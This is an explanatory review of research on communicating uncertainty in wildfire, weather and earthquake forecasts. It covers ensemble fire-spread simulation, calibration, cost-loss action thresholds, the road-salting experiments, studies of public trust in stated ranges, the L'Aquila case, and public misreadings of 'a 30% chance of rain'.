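# Communicating uncertainty in wildfire and other natural-hazard forecasts to the public

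## What an uncertain hazard forecast says and what it means to understand it

Forecasts of wildfires, storms, floods, earthquakes and volcanic eruptions are uncertain, and the agencies that issue them have to decide whether and how to tell the public about that uncertainty. The simplest option is a point forecast, which gives a single value or outcome and no uncertainty, such as "the river will crest at 49 feet" or "the fire will reach the ridge tonight." A probabilistic forecast instead gives the chances of possible outcomes. Meteorologists, fire scientists, psychologists and map designers have all studied how well laypeople understand these chances, but they have not always defined understanding in the same way.

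A typical wildfire statement is that there is a 10–40% chance that your house will be in the burn zone. In *Transparent Risks*, Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) showed statements like this to volunteers who imagined living in a cabin near a fire. The burn zone is the ground that the fire burns, and the forecast event is that the house is within it. The forecast is specific to your house, since a neighbour half a mile away may face a different chance. The two percentages are the lower and upper ends of a probability range for the event.

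The statement lacks a time window, so a reader cannot tell whether the chance applies until tonight or until the autumn rains. A reader also cannot tell whether the figures account for firefighting. NWCG's *FSPro*, a training page for US fire staff, makes this clear in its example, where the fire has a 60 to 80% probability of reaching the places managers want to protect if nobody takes any management action.

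### Counting simulated fires

Forecasters estimate the chance that a wildfire will reach a house by simulating the fire many times. A single simulation using the best available estimate of the wind gives a point forecast. An ensemble is a set of simulations that differ in weather, fuel or model physics. A place's burn probability is the modelled chance that it burns within a stated period, calculated as the share of runs in which the fire reaches it. If the fire reaches a house in 200 of 1,000 runs, the house's burn probability is 20%.

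*A Method for Ensemble Wildland Fire Simulation* (Finney, Grenfell and colleagues, 2010) describes how FSPro (Fire Spread Probability), a program that US agencies use on large fires, repeatedly simulates the spread of a fire that is already burning. The program starts from the fire's present edge and from maps of fuel and terrain. For the first days it can use the ordinary weather forecast. After that it generates plausible weather by creating a series of daily fuel-moisture values from 10 to 20 years of local records and drawing each day's wind at random from a nearby station's records for that time of year. It simulates the fire's growth under that weather, marks the map cells that burned, and repeats the process with a new series.

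Analysts repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, because the order of dry, damp, windy and calm days affects where a fire goes. With 245 combinations of moisture and wind for each day, a week has 245<sup>7</sup> possible sequences, or about 53 quadrillion. Finney and colleagues repeated one analysis with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 runs. The burn probabilities varied less as the number of runs rose, but those below about 10% still varied the most relative to their size.

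FSPro varies only the weather and the fuel moisture that goes with it. In *A Framework for Conducting and Communicating Probabilistic Wildland Fire Forecasts*, Coen, Johnson and colleagues (2024) built separate ensembles that varied the weather, the amount of fuel or the physics. Their model, CAWFE, simulates how the fire's heat alters the wind that drives it. They applied it to the Tubbs Fire of 2017, the Caldor Fire of 2021 and the Mosquito Fire of 2022, all in California, with 12 to 26 runs in each ensemble. With so few runs, the percentages are coarse, because a single run accounts for about 4 percentage points in an ensemble of 26 and about 8 in an ensemble of 12.

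Coen and colleagues chose these fires because small differences between runs had a good chance to grow, but the spread was narrower than they expected. For the Caldor Fire, they varied fuel loads from the lowest to the highest in a national database for each vegetation type, and the simulated fires looked remarkably alike. For the Mosquito Fire, they started 26 runs, each from a different weather forecast. The runs clustered around the main body of the fire, and all of them missed the real fire's sudden advance to the southeast. Another 17 runs with altered physics spread more widely. One outlier among them produced a rapid advance, but its direction was off by 45 degrees.

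Ground to the southeast could therefore have had a burn probability of zero in the weather ensemble and still burned. Coen and colleagues suggest that forecasts of 12 to 34 hours may have been too short for the runs to diverge. Runs can agree closely because the fire is predictable or because they all share a fault, and the percentage looks the same in both cases.

### What the percentage counts

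The share of runs that produce an outcome is a good estimate of its real chance only if the runs represent possible futures in proportion to how likely they are. For this reason, Coen and colleagues object to earlier ensembles that sampled fuel loads from the whole natural range as if all were equally likely. They also doubt FSPro's reliance on past winds, which may be a poor guide on an extreme day.

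A probability's reference class is the set of cases used to calculate it. For a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, the usual reference class is days like tomorrow. For FSPro, it is simulated fires that spread from the present fire's edge with no firefighting. Burn probabilities from different tools can have different reference classes. IFTDSS, a US planning tool for managing fuel, also reports a burn probability, which IFTDSS's *Burn Probability* illustrates with a count out of 17,000 simulated fires. According to IFTDSS's *Landscape Burn Probability Outputs*, those fires burn for a single period under one fixed set of weather conditions, whereas FSim, a model for regional and national assessments, simulates fires over many days and a whole season. The same page warns users not to compare figures even between two IFTDSS runs.

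The chance also depends on the time window. In fourteen days a fire can reach everything it reaches in seven, and may reach more, so a house's chance of being reached stays the same or rises as the window lengthens. A 40% chance over a week doesn't show whether the danger falls on Monday or on Sunday.

The outcome for one house in one fire cannot show whether a stated probability was right, because the house either burns or does not, but forecasters can check many forecasts together. Forecasts are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities predict. Of all the cases given a 20% chance, for example, the event should happen in about a fifth. The US Geological Survey (USGS) publishes such a comparison for its daily forecast of the chance that a one-acre fire will grow beyond 500 acres. The figures below, from USGS's *WFPI-based Fire Spread Probability (WFSP)*,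 cover 2001 to 2015.

| Predicted chance of growing past 500 acres | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 0–0.5% | 0.19% |
| 0.5–1% | 0.83% |
| 1–2% | 1.35% |
| 2–5% | 3.56% |
| 5–10% | 6.95% |
| 10–20% | 13.86% |
| 20–30% | 20.63% |
| over 30% | 34.19% |

Every observed share falls within the predicted class. USGS also tested each year against predictions built from the other years. Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. About 3% of these small fires grew large overall, so a forecaster who announced 3% for every place on every day would be well calibrated but would not tell people where or when the risk was higher.

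Forecasts of fire spread are harder to check. Finney and colleagues compared FSPro's maps with 91 real fires from 2007 to 2009. If the maps were well calibrated, one fire in ten should have just reached the line marking 10% burn probability. The farthest tips of the real fires reached low-probability areas more often than predicted, but the fires tended to burn less total area than the simulated average. Firefighting probably explains part of the difference in area.

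### Ranges of outcomes and ranges of chances

An ensemble can also produce a prediction interval, a range expected to contain the true value with a stated probability. If a forecaster sorts 1,000 simulated fires by size and sets aside the 100 smallest and the 100 largest, the remaining 800 span an 80% prediction interval. The forecaster might publish this as an 80% chance that the fire will burn between 2,000 and 9,000 hectares. This is a range of fire sizes, whereas the statement about the house gives a range of chances for a yes-or-no outcome.

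A prediction interval is easy to misread when it is given without its probability. Before the 1997 Red River flood in North Dakota, the National Weather Service published two flood heights. People in Grand Forks generally did not realise that the water could rise well above both, according to the National Research Council's *Communicating Forecast Uncertainty* (2006).

A forecaster may give a probability as a range for two different reasons, and the wording of the range does not show which one applies. Sometimes the forecaster is unsure of the probability itself. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, illustrate this with a coin that someone has flipped and covered. The chance of heads is one half, but a person who suspects a trick coin has reason to doubt that figure too. In other cases the forecaster has a finer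 figure and has grouped it with others, as with the 10–40% range in the wildfire experiment. Matzen and colleagues divided their coarsest maps into three probability bands, areas whose points all share one probability range. Where the range was 10–40%, the underlying chance was 10–20%, 20–30% or 30–40%, but the volunteers never saw this finer figure. Outcomes were matched to the underlying chances, so the house burned in 2 of the 15 trials with a chance of 10–20%.

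### When a chance is high enough to act on

A protective action is a step taken to reduce harm, such as evacuating or clearing vegetation, and it costs something whether or not the fire comes. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, set out the standard rule for weighing the two. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting avoids if the event happens, and *p* the probability of the event. A person who does nothing faces an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Acting is worthwhile when that expected loss exceeds *C*, which is the same as saying

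*p* > *C* / *L*.

The ratio *C*/*L* is the action threshold, the probability above which protective action is worth its cost.

Suppose a household can load a van and spend two nights elsewhere for $300, and that doing so would save belongings worth $6,000 if the house burned. Leaving is worth the cost if the probability of burning is above 300/6,000, or 5%. At 20%, the expected loss from doing nothing is $1,200, so the household should leave. At 2%, it is $120, so the household should wait. If the forecast is 10–40%, the household should leave, since even 10% is above its threshold. A second household has horses to move, which would cost $1,500 for the same $6,000 saved, so its threshold is 25%. It should stay if the probability is 10% but leave if it is 40%, so it cannot decide from the range alone. The precision a reader needs from a forecast therefore depends on the reader's threshold.

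The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated and that a person can put a number on the loss. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in *L*, and the threshold becomes very low when lives are at stake. People also differ in what they stand to lose. In *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues asked 74 people at a weather-forecasting event for their own thresholds. Most would plan a beach trip once the chance of warm, dry weather passed about 70%. They would leave a campsite at lower chances of dangerous wind, and Rodwell and colleagues concluded that a presenter should certainly raise the alarm at 30%.

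A yes-or-no forecast has to serve people who differ in how much a precaution costs them relative to the loss it could prevent. Palmer and Richardson compared a single high-resolution forecast with an ensemble for summer rain over Europe in 2014. The ensemble was worth more at every ratio of cost to loss. For users with very low or very high ratios, the single forecast was no better than knowing how often such rain usually falls. Low ratios are typical of hazards, where a cheap precaution can prevent a large loss.

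### Four things called understanding

Studies that report whether people "understood" a forecast have measured different things. *In Pursuit of Error* (Hullman, Qiao and colleagues, 2019) classified 86 user studies of graphics that show uncertainty and found 372 separate lines of evaluation. Of these, 241 concerned performance, which includes extracting information, making inferences and making decisions. Another 67 concerned the user's experience, such as satisfaction. Evaluators tended to score performance as accuracy and to neglect the quality of decisions. Van der Bles and colleagues treat trust separately from what people understand and what they do.

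Repeating the figure is the least demanding of these. Someone can answer "10 to 40%" when asked for the chance that the house will be in the burn zone and still not know what the figure is a percentage of.

A correct inference draws a conclusion that the forecast doesn't state, for instance that the house is more likely to escape than to burn. Finney and colleagues list some wrong inferences from FSPro maps that have a line joining the points with an 80% burn probability. People may think that 80% of the fire will lie inside the line, or that the whole area inside has at least an 80% chance of burning. Both are wrong because FSPro calculates the burn probability of each point separately. If half the runs send the fire up a north slope and the other half send it up a south slope, every point on both slopes has a burn probability of 50%, but no run burns both slopes. Coen and colleagues mention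 another misreading, in which people mistake the map for the predicted outline of the growing fire. This is a deterministic construal error, which means reading information about uncertainty as if it described something certain.

People decide well when they choose the best action given the probability of the hazard and their own costs and losses. A single outcome is a poor test of whether they did. The household with the 5% threshold decides well if it leaves when the probability is 20%, even though its house will survive four times out of five. Researchers therefore score decisions over many trials, often using small payments to set the threshold, as Matzen and colleagues did.

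Trust is the willingness to rely on the forecast or its source. It does not prove the other three, since people can trust a figure they have misread. Whether they should trust it depends largely on calibration.

These measures can give very different results for rain forecasts. Ripberger, Bell and colleagues (2020) reviewed 327 studies in *Research Guided Recommendations for Communicating Uncertainty and Probabilities*. In several of them, a large share of the public, sometimes a majority, could not correctly say what a percentage chance of rain refers to, though the size of that share depends partly on how researchers word the correct answer. Yet nearly all the studies on whether probabilities are useful found that people given a probabilistic forecast made better decisions, had more trust or understood more than people given a point forecast. A commuter can sensibly take an umbrella at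 60% and leave it at home at 10% without being able to say exactly what the percentage refers to.

Some of the variation comes from the readers, who differ in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, including probabilities. A numerate reader sees, for example, that 10% and 1 in 10 are the same chance and that 1 in 100 is a smaller one. Before the wildfire task, Matzen and colleagues tested their volunteers' numeracy, ability to read graphs and willingness to take risks. Professionals vary too. *There's a Chance of What?* (2022), a project on tropical cyclone forecasts, assesses forecasters and emergency managers as well as the public, and counts numeracy among the barriers to using probabilities. However, Ripberger and colleagues cite evidence that more numerate people may be more inclined than others to interpret figures on politically sensitive topics to fit what they already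 believe.

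## Deciding whether to publish the uncertainty

Weather services have long been able to calculate probabilities but rarely pass them on to outside users, according to *Promoting the use of probabilistic weather forecasts* (Fundel, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2019), which describes work at the German weather service. *Communicating Probability Forecasts* (Mylne, 2023), a review for the UK Met Office, lists forecasters' objections. Conversations often open with "People don't understand probabilities", stated as a known fact. Others argue that people only make yes-or-no decisions, that customers want the forecaster to decide for them, or that admitting uncertainty will undermine confidence in forecasts.

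LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, quotes a general in the US Army Corps of Engineers who told atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm's track did not help the Corps, which wanted "less data and more decision-level information".

Officials also worry that people will wait too long, because a low probability can sound like a reason to stay. A household with an action threshold of 5% should leave if the chance of burning is 8%, yet many people would hear 8% as "probably fine". An evacuation order that gives no probability avoids this problem.

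The main argument for publishing the uncertainty is that people start preparing at different probabilities. Fundel and colleagues cite a survey that asked emergency managers when they would start preparing for a hypothetical storm. About 30% chose a probability of 50%, and about 35% chose 70%. If a weather service issues a yes-or-no warning at 60%, the warning comes too late for the first group and too early for the second. The forecaster has in effect decided for both groups without knowing how burdensome precautions would be for either. Fundel and colleagues concede that publishing probabilities might not change much in practice, since emergency managers often have to wait for an official warning before they act.

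People also doubt point forecasts, so leaving out the uncertainty makes them guess how wrong the forecast might be. LeClerc asked students who had to prevent ice on roads how they had used a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. Among those who described a cut-off for acting, the most common was 34°F, two degrees above freezing.

### The road-salting experiments

LeClerc and the psychologist Susan Joslyn, who began publishing these experiments in 2012, tested the arguments with a computer game that Roulston and colleagues had devised. The player manages a road-maintenance company through 120 winter days. Each day, the player sees a forecast of the overnight low and either spends $1,000 on salt or risks a $6,000 penalty if the temperature falls to 32°F or below. The action threshold is 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%, so the best strategy is to salt whenever the chance of freezing is 17% or more.

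In the first experiment, 304 psychology students played the game, and LeClerc analysed the results of 284. One group saw only a point forecast, such as an expected low of 35°F. Two other groups also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth group saw the point forecast and advice from a computer program, but not the chance of freezing. The program recommended salting whenever that chance was at least 17%. The forecasts were off by an average of 3.3°F on half the days and 6.5°F on the other half.

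LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost, not by its outcome. The table gives the results for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The two error columns cover only days close to the threshold. Trust is on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Forecast | Cost above the best strategy, per day | Salted when the chance was 10–16% | Did not salt when the chance was 17–23% | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
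| Point forecast | $330 | 30% | 51% | 2.1 |
| Point forecast and advice | $293 | 22% | 51% | 2.2 |
| With percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% | 2.6 |
| With frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% | 2.8 |

The percentage format removed about a third of the excess cost and the frequency format slightly more, but the difference between the two groups was not significant. Advice alone was not significantly better than the point forecast.

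All four groups were still far from the best strategy, which cost an average of $962 a day. A player who ignored the forecasts and salted every day would have spent $1,000 a day, less than any group's average. The payment scheme may have contributed to the high spending. Students earned cash only if they finished with more money than daily salting would have left them, so those who salted every day earned nothing, and those who took risks and lost were no worse off.

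The results also partly support the worry about waiting too long. Students who saw a percentage rarely wasted salt, but on days when the chance was just above the threshold, they more often failed to salt than students who saw only a temperature. Students who reported a cut-off as a percentage put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the correct figure. Only two students in the percentage and frequency groups described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Giving the chance as a number still helped overall because students who saw it distinguished better between low and high chances across the whole range.

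Numbers also changed how students reacted to less accurate forecasts. LeClerc compared 22 days on which salting was the right choice in both halves of the game. Students shown a percentage or frequency salted on 64% of these days when the forecasts were more accurate and on 72% when they were less accurate. For the other two groups, the share fell from 63% to 58%.

This benefit depended on the order of the forecasts. Among the 134 students who started with the less accurate half, the four groups performed about equally well, so including a probability did not make up for the poor early forecasts. When these students moved on to the more accurate half, they still trusted the forecasts less and made worse decisions than students who had started with that half.

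LeClerc then tried to make the advice more persuasive in a second experiment with 169 students. Some read how the program calculated its threshold, and others read why following the advice would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation lowered the average cost of their decisions or increased their trust. But students who received advice made fewer errors near the threshold, about 35% compared with 41% for those who saw only a point forecast.

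A third experiment, with 178 students, combined advice with a number. The average decision cost $1,034 a day with advice and a percentage, $1,054 with advice and a frequency, and $1,121 with a point forecast. LeClerc recommends the combination, but no group saw a number without advice, so the comparison doesn't show how much the advice added. Students who had both advice and a percentage were still reluctant to act at low probabilities, and failed to salt on 60% of the days just above the threshold.

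### False alarms

In the "cry wolf" effect, people stop responding to warnings after too many false alarms. This could explain why the advice did so little in the first experiment. On the days with more accurate forecasts, the program recommended salting 42 times, but it did not freeze on 25 of those nights. Students followed the advice for an average of three days before abandoning it.

An agency can reduce false alarms by raising the probability at which it warns, but it will then miss more events. LeClerc and Joslyn compared this remedy with adding a probability to the warning, in an experiment published in 2015. In it, 388 students played a road-salting game covering 60 days, and LeClerc analysed the results of 354 of them. The penalty for not salting before a freeze was $5,000, which made a 20% chance of freezing the correct threshold for salting. The program recommended salting at a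 chance of 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. Half of these groups also saw the chance of freezing, and a further group saw only a point forecast. It froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

| Program advised salting at | Times it did so | False alarms | Freezes it missed | Average cost per day, advice only | Average cost per day, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
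| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

For students who saw only advice, raising the program's threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to cost, trust or compliance. Adding the probability to the advice at the 20% threshold cut the average cost by $59 a day. It also raised compliance, which LeClerc measured by comparing students' decisions with those of people who had not seen the advice. Students' decisions matched the advice 11% more often than those people's decisions without the probability, and 20% more often with it. Trust rose from 2.4 to 2.8 on a six-point scale, but this difference fell just short of significance.

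Higher trust did not always mean higher compliance. Across both formats, trust was highest when the program warned of a freeze only if the chance was at least 40%, which produced the fewest false alarms. But at that threshold the advice had no measurable effect on what students did, and the program missed 11 of the 18 freezes. An agency that judged its warnings only by surveying trust could therefore choose a threshold that protects people less.

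More than half of the warnings were false alarms in every group, so the experiment cannot show how people respond when false alarms are rare. An unnecessary evacuation also has more serious consequences than wasting imaginary salt. The field evidence that LeClerc reviews is mixed. Some studies found that earlier false alarms contributed to people's decisions to stay during hurricanes. Others suggest that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will leave again next time, and that some people stay because they think official warnings ignore their own circumstances.

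### Trust in the number and trust in the agency

When officials fear losing trust, they may fear that people will doubt either the figure or the agency. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) measured these separately in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Their experiments were about present facts, so they apply to forecasts only indirectly.

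In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the single figure with a statement that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". The range did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the people who wrote the report, but the vague statement reduced both.

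Van der Bles and colleagues then pooled this experiment with three others, for a total of 4,249 participants. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually called a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Stated uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Single figure with a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Single figure with a vague statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

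The range had no detectable effect on trust in the source, but its format affected trust in the number. In the third experiment, reporting a fall in unemployment of "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not lower trust in the number, but giving the range without the central figure or writing "±99,000" did. Readers who saw only the word "estimated" did not notice any uncertainty.

The fourth experiment used migration figures, a more divisive subject. People hostile to immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but stating the uncertainty affected them no differently from other people. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, reached a different conclusion about prior beliefs. They expected people to lose trust in a communicator who attaches uncertainty to evidence those people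 already agree with.

Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the live *BBC News* website, where 1,531 readers saw different versions of an article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made readers see the figure as less certain, but it did not reduce their trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found similar results in a larger replication, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale but did not significantly affect trust in the source. A vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number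 by 0.26 points and in the source by 0.12.

Kerr and colleagues' second study is closer to a hazard forecast. Some of its 2,309 UK participants read a projection of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Others read about the past week's deaths. The range did not significantly affect trust in the number or the source for either current or projected figures. The vague statement again lowered trust in the number, but this time it did not change trust in the source.

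*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies from many fields, 23 of which had individually found no effect, and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source. The effect may still depend on the kind of uncertainty. In *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, Gustafson and Rice found that most of the harmful effects in 48 experiments came from messages that presented uncertainty as disagreement among scientists.

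The evidence therefore gives agencies little reason to hide a quantified uncertainty to protect their reputation, but some reason to avoid saying only that "there is some uncertainty". A small loss of trust in the number is not necessarily harmful because, as van der Bles and colleagues point out, it is reasonable for people to rely less on a figure once they learn it is uncertain.

Publishing uncertainty raised trust in the first road-salting experiment but not in any of the experiments by van der Bles, Kerr and their colleagues. One possible reason is that the students in the road-salting experiment saw what happened after each forecast. A low of 30°F makes a point forecast of 35°F look wrong, but a forecast with a 20% chance of freezing allows for it. People who read a single statistic once have no such experience.

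### Reassurance before the L'Aquila earthquake

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake struck the Italian city of L'Aquila and killed more than 300 people. Tremors had already alarmed residents, and a government commission had met to assess the risk. Its spokesperson told the public there was nothing to worry about. In the essay *But since the affairs of men rest still uncertain*, the physicist Shore (2012) argues that this was false and that the scientists on the commission should have corrected it. Although they could not know that a large earthquake was coming, they could not rule one out.

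In 2012 a court convicted scientists and officials over the reassurance and sentenced them to substantial prison terms. Thousands of scientists protested that the court was punishing people for failing to predict an earthquake. According to Shore, the prosecutor had accepted from the start that nobody could have predicted it, and the charge concerned misleading statements that led people to take fewer precautions. Residents testified that they had changed their usual response to tremors because of what the commission said. An appeal court overturned most of the convictions in 2014.

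The case shows how an agency can endanger people by leaving out the chance that a hazard will occur. A point forecast of "no earthquake" removes people's reason for taking precautions they would otherwise take. Residents who usually went outside after a tremor faced only a cold night by doing so, so even a very small chance of an earthquake was reason enough to go.

The L'Aquila case does not show that publishing a probability would have saved anyone. Many press reports put the chance of the earthquake below 0.001%, and residents might have found that figure just as reassuring. No one can observe what the same people would have done after a different statement. The residents testified after the disaster, when they knew the consequences of their decisions. The courts had to decide whether particular people were criminally responsible, not which message works best.

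Shore's alternative was to say that the pattern of tremors had changed and that people should take more care. Officials may fear that such advice will damage their credibility if nothing happens. There is a little evidence on how people respond to such advice when it is given. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, a Canadian public-health review, describes a study with a scenario in which experts disagreed about an invented microorganism in tap water. Participants trusted the government marginally more when it called the microorganism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

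### Which people and decisions the experiments cover

The students in LeClerc's experiments were about 19 years old on average and all took introductory psychology at one American university. They made the same small financial decision dozens of times and learned the result immediately. A family deciding whether to leave before a wildfire may face that choice only once, with children or animals to move and relatives to consult. The trust experiments used much broader samples, including a national sample of the UK population, but they recorded what people said about a figure, not whether they acted on it.

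The probabilities in the game were also fairly high, between 8% and 51%. Many hazards call for action at 1% or less, and students who saw a percentage did worst at the lower end of the tested range. Mylne's conclusion that people "make better decisions" with probabilities holds on average across a range of forecasts, but it is much less certain for a rare and deadly event, where an agency has good reason to publish advice together with the number.

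Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, examined whether including numbers in forecasts disadvantages some people. In three further studies with the road-salting task, the effects of education and age were inconsistent and sometimes contradictory. Education may matter more for trust. The earlier review by van der Bles and colleagues mentions focus groups in which less-educated women trusted information less when it came with a confidence interval, a range showing how precise an estimate is.

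More numerate people made better decisions with numerical forecasts in all three of Grounds's studies, but the numbers did not substantially impair any group's decisions. When Grounds left age, education and the other characteristics out of the analysis, more numerate people also did better with forecasts that contained no probability. Numeracy may therefore help people weigh a cost against a possible loss, which they have to do whether or not the agency publishes the probability.

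## Stating the event, the place and the period

An agency that publishes a percentage also has to say what the percentage refers to. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five out of every ten patients develop one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. They understood the number but applied it to the wrong reference class, and the psychiatrist saw many patients before thinking to check how they interpreted it.

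People can easily make the same mistake with a forecast for one day or one fire, because the event happens only once. *What are we weighting for?* (2020), a paper on how people treat probabilities, asks of a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, "in 70% of what will it rain?" Today the answer is often 70% of a weather service's simulations of tomorrow. Before computer models, forecasters compared the day's measurements with old records, so the answer was closer to 70% of the past days that followed similar weather.

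### What people think a 30% chance of rain means

Most people encounter ensemble forecasts only as the percentage chance of rain in a phone app, according to the Met Office's *Why probability is the key to future weather forecasts*. The US National Weather Service defines this percentage as the chance that a measurable amount of rain or snow will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a specified period. If the forecasts are well calibrated, at least a trace of rain falls on 3 out of 10 days with a 30% forecast.

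In the autumn of 2002, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked 750 people in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Respondents could choose rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow, which is the correct answer.

| City | People surveyed | Rain percentages in the mass media | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 | Days |
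| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 | Time |
| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s | Time |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet | Time |
| Athens | 108 | None | Time |

About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose "days", about a quarter chose "time" and a few chose "region". In the European cities, only a fifth to a third chose "days", and more people named it the worst answer than named either of the others. One person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd". When respondents explained the forecast in their own words, several in New York and Berlin said that 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

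People in Amsterdam had seen rain percentages for 27 years and still preferred the "time" answer. The Dutch weather service may have added to the confusion, because its website introduced the percentage as the meteorologist's degree of certainty but then translated 10–30% as "almost nowhere" and 30–70% as "in some places".

Later surveys elsewhere found similar confusion. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig asked a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany the question (*Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, 2020). Only 23% chose "days", and 47% chose the share of the area. Among 144 experts at the German weather service, 77% chose "days", but 21% chose the area. In 2023, the fact-checking site Snopes reported on viral social media videos that claimed, as a supposed correction, that 30% in a weather app means rain is certain in 30% of the area.

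The "area" and "time" readings are both deterministic construal errors, because they treat rain as certain and leave open only where or for how long it will fall. Fleischhut and colleagues point out that the area reading can damage trust. If the whole area stays dry, a person with that reading will think the forecast was wrong, although most days with a 30% forecast should be dry.

### How the question affects the answer

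Some of the apparent confusion comes from the answer options researchers offer. Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, asked 92 Americans to rate several explanations of a rain forecast. The "days" wording was rated hardest to understand and imagine, and about a third of participants called it absolutely incomprehensible.

Juanchich and Sirota then replaced it with a new correct answer, that rain will fall "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts". Of 114 Americans, 59% chose this answer, 20% chose the region and 10% the time. When asked more directly what was uncertain, 73% recognised that it might not rain at all.

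The 59% may be too high. In a pilot test, 29% of people thought the new wording referred to a count of forecasters, and the main study did not offer "forecasters" as a separate answer, so some people may have picked the correct option for the wrong reason. The 73% is better evidence because it comes from a question about whether rain was certain, which did not depend on the word "ensemble".

Wording also affected results in a US survey by Morss and colleagues (2008). *Not as gloomy as we thought* reports that 29% of respondents chose the "days" answer in one version of the question and 19% in another, but only 7% chose it both times. Most people seem to have no settled definition and to choose whichever answer sounds best at the time. *That's not what my app says*, a more recent survey of weather-app users, found that a majority interpreted the percentage correctly.

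Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend always stating the reference class. Their suggested wording for a 30% chance of rain explains that the figure does not refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and that at least a trace of rain follows 3 out of 10 such predictions. The evidence for this remedy is mixed. Ripberger and colleagues cite research in which stating the reference class increased correct interpretations, but *Not as gloomy as we thought* describes the gains from such explanations as slight, if any. Juanchich and Sirota (2016), in *How to improve people's interpretation of probabilities of precipitation*, tested two remedies in studies with 1,337 people and found that most people in the UK and the US did not interpret the forecast correctly. About 3 in 10 thought the percentage meant the share of the time it would rain, and 2 in 10 thought it meant the share of the region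 that would get rain.

### Deciding well without the official definition

Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked their respondents how high the chance of rain would have to be before they took an umbrella on a one-hour errand. The average was 55.9% for those who chose "days", 53.5% for "time" and 50.6% for "region", so the misreadings made little difference to when people would take an umbrella.

*Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?* (Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result from a street survey of 274 people in and around Reading, England. Only 27% chose the "days" answer, but respondents generally made appropriate choices when they had to change plans or pick a time for an outdoor activity. Many of those who answered "other" had restated the forecast, which suggests that they understood it better than their score shows.

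The area reading does little harm because if rain were certain to fall on 30% of the region, and you had no idea which part, your own chance of getting wet would still be 30%. The time reading is more dangerous for anyone who needs a whole dry day. Juanchich and Sirota give the example of a farmer who takes a 20% chance of rain to mean that rain is certain, postpones the harvest and loses part of the crop.

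The evidence from more serious hazards is thin. In a review for England's Environment Agency, *How the public and professional partners make sense of information about risk*, Kashefi and Walker (2009) describe US experiments on hurricane warnings. Residents understood the probabilities well, but their decisions to evacuate depended most on the advice or orders of local officials. Kashefi and Walker suggest that agencies should find out how people use a forecast before trying to teach them exactly what it means.

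For wildfires, the area reading could also give a household roughly the right chance of its own house burning. But the household would still judge the forecast by the wrong standard, counting it as a false alarm if nothing in the district burned.

### One house or anywhere in town

The probability in a forecast can change greatly with the place it refers to, and experts do not always agree on which place that should be. Murphy and colleagues (1980) asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, mostly college students, about a 30% chance of rain. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that 56% thought it meant the chance of rain somewhere in the forecast area, while 39% gave the answer that Murphy and colleagues counted as correct, the chance at one particular point, such as your own house. Only 3% thought it meant rain over 30% of the area, and another 3% thought it meant rain for 30% of the time.

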